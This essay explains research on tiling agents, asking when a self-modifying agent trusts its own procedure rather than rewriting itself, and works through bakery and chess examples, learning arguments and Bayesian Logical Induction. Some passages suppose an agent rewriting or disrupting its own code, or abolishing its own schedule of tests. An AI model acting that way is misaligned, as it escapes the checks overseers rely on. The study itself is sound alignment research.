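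The second replacement, *naive action coordination*, is stricter than the condition it replaces. The agent must be certain that learning its response to one other observation would never change which action is best here, as long as that response is not a self-modification. The bakery's program fails this test because tomorrow's best route is the bridge if it loads now (worth 10, against 6 for the ring road), but the ring road if it leaves the loading until morning (worth 5, against 2 for the bridge). It still satisfies the main version of action coordination if it expects to load now, because that version considers only the route in the best pair. The main version is a considerable improvement on the naive one, since most plans involve later steps that depend on earlier ones.

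To see how the shorter proof works, change the example so that a van loaded in the morning can still cross the bridge before it jams, and loading in the morning is worth 7 with the bridge and 5 with the ring road. The bridge is now best whatever the program does tonight. The proof for the rewrite that fixes the ring road begins as before, with a value of 5.8. It then keeps the pretended rewrite in place and improves only the route, which gives 9.8. Faith in argmax replaces the bridge with "whichever route is best given that I pretend to rewrite". Naive action coordination removes the words "given that I pretend to rewrite", and knowledge of decision procedure removes the rest. The result is

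E(u | α(*o*) = ⌜*m*⌝) ≤ E(u | α(*o*) = ⌜*m̂*⌝).

So the stricter condition also yields a stronger conclusion, that a rewrite is worth no more than its own twin, even if the twin is a poor choice. The main version shows only that a rewrite is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

### How narrow the class of rewrites is

Each rewrite in the third theorem replaces the agent's response to one observation with an action that the agent names in advance. The bakery's program can consider the rewrite "if tomorrow looks like this, take the ring road". It can't consider installing a different route planner, which would change its response to every morning's orders at once, or making an edit that inspects the existing code to determine what to change. Appel's theorem compares whole programs, so it covers a much wider range of successors, though only those whose next move the agent can work out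 in time.

Demski and colleagues think it should be possible to relax this restriction considerably, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent that permanently changes its responses to infinitely many observations never finishes seeing the consequences, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

The proof also needs an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations, because the descriptions "joint" and "solo" both refer to a calculation the agent performs. Demski and colleagues, who call their results mathematical sketches, suggest that Christiano's system of probabilistic self-reference could make this rigorous, but no computer could run that system. Even within the narrow class, the theorem shows only that the agent never strictly prefers a rewrite. Ties should be common, since an edit that carries no penalty and commits the agent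 to the action it was going to take anyway is worth exactly as much as leaving the code alone. Appel's agent keeps its own procedure in a tie, but UDT 1.0 has no such rule, so an agent that meets all five assumptions might still rewrite itself.

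## Whether an agent can know how good its choice will be before making it

Faith in joint argmax requires an agent to value a choice it has not yet made at least as highly as the best choice it could name. Demski and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to this assumption, which is that the agent must know or overestimate the value of the action its maximisation will output, even if it does not know which action that will be. They liken this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

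It is only "almost" a violation because an agent can sometimes learn the value of the best option without finding that option. In the late 1940s John Nash proved that the first player can always win the board game Hex, but his proof does not identify a winning move. A player who knows the proof knows that the best opening move wins, but can't be sure how good their own will be, because they may not find a winning one.

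An agent might know only that its search returns the best available move. Suppose a chess player is sure of this, and thinks it equally likely that the best move wins 50 per cent of the time and that it wins 80 per cent. The player then gives "I play the move my search returns" a 65 per cent chance of winning. If a completed analysis would put the best move at 80 per cent, the player's estimate is 15 points lower than the assumption requires. If it would put the best move at 50 per cent, the player's estimate is too high, which the assumption allows. A player who expected to win with whatever move their search returned would always meet the requirement, however bad the search. An agent with coherent probabilities can't be that optimistic, because its estimate for the generic claim must be an average of its estimates for the specific ones, but an agent that is short of computing time may not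 have coherent probabilities.

A *reflective oracle* would meet the demand by removing the uncertainty. It is an idealised device that lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling, Demski rejects this solution because such computation does not appear feasible in our universe. The oracle also makes trust too easy, since the agent can foresee everything its successor will do.

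### When fixing the move in advance is a mistake

Suppose a chess program can commit itself now to its next move or leave the move to a search that it will run later. It expects a quiet move to win 60 per cent of the time and a tempting sacrifice to win 40 per cent, whichever way it arrives at the move. It has not run the search yet, and it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the search will choose the sacrifice. The generic claim "I play whatever my search chooses" is then worth

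0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.54,

so the program expects to gain 0.06 by committing itself to the quiet move. The search need not have any real weakness for sacrifices. The program may simply not have had time to work out that the search would choose the quiet move.

A program with an excellent search can miss the requirement by even more. This time, suppose the sacrifice has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and the search will find out whether it is. A sound sacrifice wins 90 per cent of the time and an unsound one 10 per cent, while the quiet move still wins 60 per cent. The search will choose the sacrifice only if it is sound, so the generic claim is worth

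0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66.

The specific claim "I play the sacrifice" is worth 0.90, which is 0.24 more than the generic claim, because the sacrifice must be sound if the program plays it. But committing to the sacrifice now would be worth only 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.26. Fine-grained fairness equates the value of a commitment with the conditional value of the action, so it would lead the program into this blunder.

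The bakery's program had the same problem when tomorrow's procedure was going to learn whether the bridge was open. An updateless agent avoids the problem there by choosing one response for an open bridge and another for a closed one. It can't do this in chess, because the program learns by calculating, and the position on the board looks the same before and after the search. Demski and colleagues therefore want a theory in which the results of calculation count as observations, and Eisenstat's Bayesian Logical Induction is an attempt to provide one.

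### An error that vanishes on average

In a reply to a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes the aim as proving that safety properties tile under reasonable assumptions, then checking what happens when those assumptions are not exactly true. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* attempts this for faith in joint argmax. Its first theorem covers a fixed error ε, and the later ones concern an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results.

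Let ε*ₜ* be the error in round *t*. The average error over the first T rounds, also called the *Cesàro mean*, is

(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*_T*) / T,

and the aim is to show that it tends to zero as T grows. Large errors may continue forever as long as they become rare. An agent that made an error of 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no other errors, would make 20 errors in the first million rounds, for an average of 0.00002.

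The learner in the proof is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, a design that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer introduced in 2023. In each round, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a predicted reward. If a hypothesis's predictions keep exceeding the agent's own estimates, the agent must test the hypothesis from time to time, and can dismiss it only if the results fall far enough short of the predictions. The agent must also not overestimate its rewards in the long run.

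For the bakery's program, the best pair of actions was to load the van now and take the bridge tomorrow, which was worth 10. The argument then goes as follows:

1. One hypothesis recommends this pair and promises slightly less than it is worth, say 9.99.
2. When the agent tests the hypothesis, it gets 10 on average. The hypothesis keeps its promise, so the agent can't dismiss it.
3. The agent's own estimates must therefore eventually reach 9.99. The same is true of 9.999 and every other number below 10.
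4. The agent can't go on expecting more than it gets, so its average reward must approach 10 too.
5. No pair is worth more than 10, so the average shortfall tends to zero.

The next best pair was worth 9.8, so the program falls at least 0.2 short of the best pair's value whenever it picks any other pair. Once its average shortfall is down to 0.01, it has picked a worse pair in at most 5 per cent of rounds.

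The theorem for UDT 1.0 also required the program to be certain that the joint and solo descriptions pick out the same route, and that it will take the route its rule selects. These requirements can be relaxed in a similar way. Suppose that two descriptions might pick out different actions, and that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one description with the other then changes the expected utility by at most the probability of a mismatch given the first description plus the probability of a mismatch given the second. If these are 3 and 2 per cent, the replacement changes expected utility by at most 0.05. Learning makes these probabilities vanish on average too, provided that the agent's estimates track its rewards and that its beliefs about which options are better are accurate.

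This part of the argument needs two further conditions. One action tonight must be the best whatever the program does tomorrow, as loading now is in the bakery's table, and the program must treat its choices tonight and tomorrow as independent. The first condition is not enough on its own. Suppose loading now is worth 0.9 if the program takes a good route tomorrow and 0.2 if it takes a bad one, while loading in the morning is worth 0.8 and 0.1. Loading now is better either way. But if the program believes it will take the bad route after loading now and the good route after loading in the morning, it values loading now at 0.2 and loading in the morning at 0.8.

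*Tiling Without Omniscience* offers two ways to drop the independence condition. The first requires only that the action the agent actually takes tonight is the best whatever it does tomorrow. The agent can check this against its own estimates, but it may end up trusting itself only among plans that don't include the best one. In the second, the agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, in an ever smaller share of rounds, which requires no conditions on the table. The agent also doesn't have to rewrite itself irreversibly as an experiment. It can pretend to edit its code, take the route the edit would have fixed, and use fine-grained fairness to infer what the real edit would be worth.

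### How far the learning argument reaches

The agent in this argument learns how good its choice will be by facing the same decision repeatedly, in a world where each pair of actions keeps the same average value. A chess player could learn the value of their next move this way by replaying one position a thousand times, but that would not help them with a position they had never seen. By the time the bakery's program has learned that its choice is worth 10, it takes the bridge in nearly every round, so it could predict its action as easily as the value.

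An average error that shrinks toward zero is also weak protection against a change that needs to happen only once. Suppose an agent rewrites its code in round 8 because it expects to gain 1 by doing so. Its average error over a million rounds would have been tiny if it had kept its code, but a different agent makes the decisions from round 9 onwards.

The commitment to explore brings back Appel's difficulty with random trials, which is that the agent expects to gain by cancelling them. The rewrites in the theorem each fix only one response, so they can't abolish the whole schedule of tests, but an agent that could edit its code more freely would have a reason to abolish it. Pretended edits also can't test fine-grained fairness. If real edits did some damage that pretended ones did not, the agent would keep overestimating real edits until it made one.

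Some of the reasoning in *Tiling Without Omniscience* is mistaken. The paper presents its conditions on learning as both necessary and sufficient for the average to vanish. The proof of necessity assumes that if rewards fail to track the value of some pair, the agent must keep choosing badly. But an agent with only one pair to choose from never chooses badly, however erratic its rewards are. An appendix also gives an example in which the effects of two choices supposedly don't add up, with values of 0.9 and 0.8 for one action and 0.7 and 0.6 for another. The effects do add up, because switching from the first action to the second lowers the value by 0.2 in both cases.

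These slips suggest a working draft. It has no author's name or date, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it must be later. It appears on the personal website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who researches AI alignment and quantitative finance. Ed is probably Eduard Kapelko. Ed's projects include a paper on cyclic ablation, the repeated removal of parts of a neural network, and Kapelko is the only author of *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), which describes such an experiment.

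### Actions that might disrupt the agent

The theorem for UDT 1.0 treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are known and certain. Demski's *Communication & Trust*, a paper for the 2025 ILIAD conference, removes this division. The agent now assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. For a robot, this risk is large when it edits its code and small when it walks across a wet floor. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement on the earlier one.

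A simple calculation, which is not Demski's, illustrates what such a change could do to the generic claim. If loading the van might crash the route planner, the bakery's program can no longer be certain that tomorrow's route will be the one its rule selects. Let *q* be the chance that tonight's action disrupts the planner. Let G be the value of leaving tomorrow's route to an undisturbed planner, and D the value of whatever happens after a disruption. Leaving aside the action's other effects, its expected utility is

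(1 − *q*) × G + *q* × D = G + *q* × (D − G).

Suppose the planner is worth 10 if left alone, and a crash would send the van round the ring road, worth 6. An action with a 2 per cent chance of causing a crash is worth 9.92, so the program prefers actions with less risk of a crash. A deliberate rewrite that fixes the bridge as the route is a disruption with *q* close to 1 and D = 10. If the program doubts its planner and puts G at only 9.6, expected utility rises with *q*, so the program looks for ways to disrupt itself. Its trust still depends on whether the generic claim is worth at least as much as the best specific one, but rewriting itself and leaving itself alone now differ only by degree.

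*Tiling Without Omniscience* suggests using the means of communication in Demski's paper for a successor that runs its own logical inductor. The present agent would tell the successor which comparisons it needs to judge well, and pass on a commitment to judge them well, instead of predicting its actions. The proofs in *Tiling Without Omniscience* don't cover this case because they rely on a single set of prices. In *Abram Demski*, the outline of a research stream at the mentoring programme MATS, Demski asks more generally when one learning process with limited rationality should come to trust another.

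### Beliefs about one's own future beliefs

The chess program with the excellent search needs a way to treat the search result as an observation. Demski and colleagues propose using the agent's complete list of beliefs at the time as the observation, so that a policy gives an action for every possible list. The program can plan to play the sacrifice if its list includes the belief that the sacrifice is sound, and the quiet move otherwise. Before the search, it expects 0.66 from this policy. Once it has the new list, it expects its own choice to be worth as much as the best named move, which is either 0.90 or 0.60.

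To evaluate the policy today, the program needs a probability for the statement "tomorrow my list of beliefs will be Q". A logical inductor can't readily provide one. On any day it has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of those statements.

*Bayesian Logical Induction*, an unpublished idea of Eisenstat's that Demski and colleagues set out in an appendix, adds rules for these very long statements. It starts with a logical inductor whose prices already obey the basic rules of probability, and rounds the prices so that only finitely many lists are possible on each day. Given that tomorrow's list is Q, today's probability for a statement φ must be the price that φ has in Q, written Q[φ]. Today's overall probability must be the average of these prices:

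P*ₙ₋₁*(φ) = Σ P*ₙ₋₁*(the list on day *n* is Q) × Q[φ],

where the sum runs over every possible list.

Suppose the program has time for only a short search, which will move its probability that the sacrifice is sound from 0.2 to either 0.9 or 0.1. If only two lists of probabilities are possible, the one with 0.9 must have probability 1/8 and the one with 0.1 must have probability 7/8, because 1/8 × 0.9 + 7/8 × 0.1 = 0.2. Weighted the same way, the two lists' probabilities for every other statement must also average to the program's current probability for that statement. When the program gets the new list, it changes its mind by an ordinary update on which list it has.

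An updateless agent also has to know when it may act on that news. Let φ now be a claim about how the agent responds to one particular list. Its value is

E(u | φ) = Σ P(*o* | φ) × E(u | φ and *o*),

where each *o* is one of the possible lists. If φ has almost no effect on how probable the lists are, or on the expected utility given any of the *other* lists, the agent can ignore those lists and choose as if it had updated. This is true in the chess example, because a plan to sacrifice when the search approves does nothing to the games in which the search disapproves. In counterfactual mugging it is false, because what the agent would do after heads determines what it gets after tails.

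Eisenstat's rules allow a useless solution in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. The averages would then balance automatically, but the agent would have given zero probability to every real change of mind. Its beliefs about shorter statements would probably not share this certainty, so the two kinds of belief would still not fit together. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete. They also sketch a version that avoids rounding by having the agent estimate how close tomorrow's list will be to a given one.

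Even if the agent has sensible probabilities for its future lists, it must be able to condition on claims such as "if my list is Q, I play the sacrifice". The inductor will not have assigned probabilities to these claims either, because they are also too long. Martín Soto proposed a rule that would help, called *universal instantiation*. Under this rule, to the extent that an agent believes a general statement, it should believe each instance of it, however long. For example, if the program believed that its search does well in every position, it would have to believe this of each particular position. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this rule, together with the requirement that the expected values of two quantities add up to the expected value of their sum, would let UDT 1.0 work for agents with limited computing time. They have not proved that such an agent would trust its successor.
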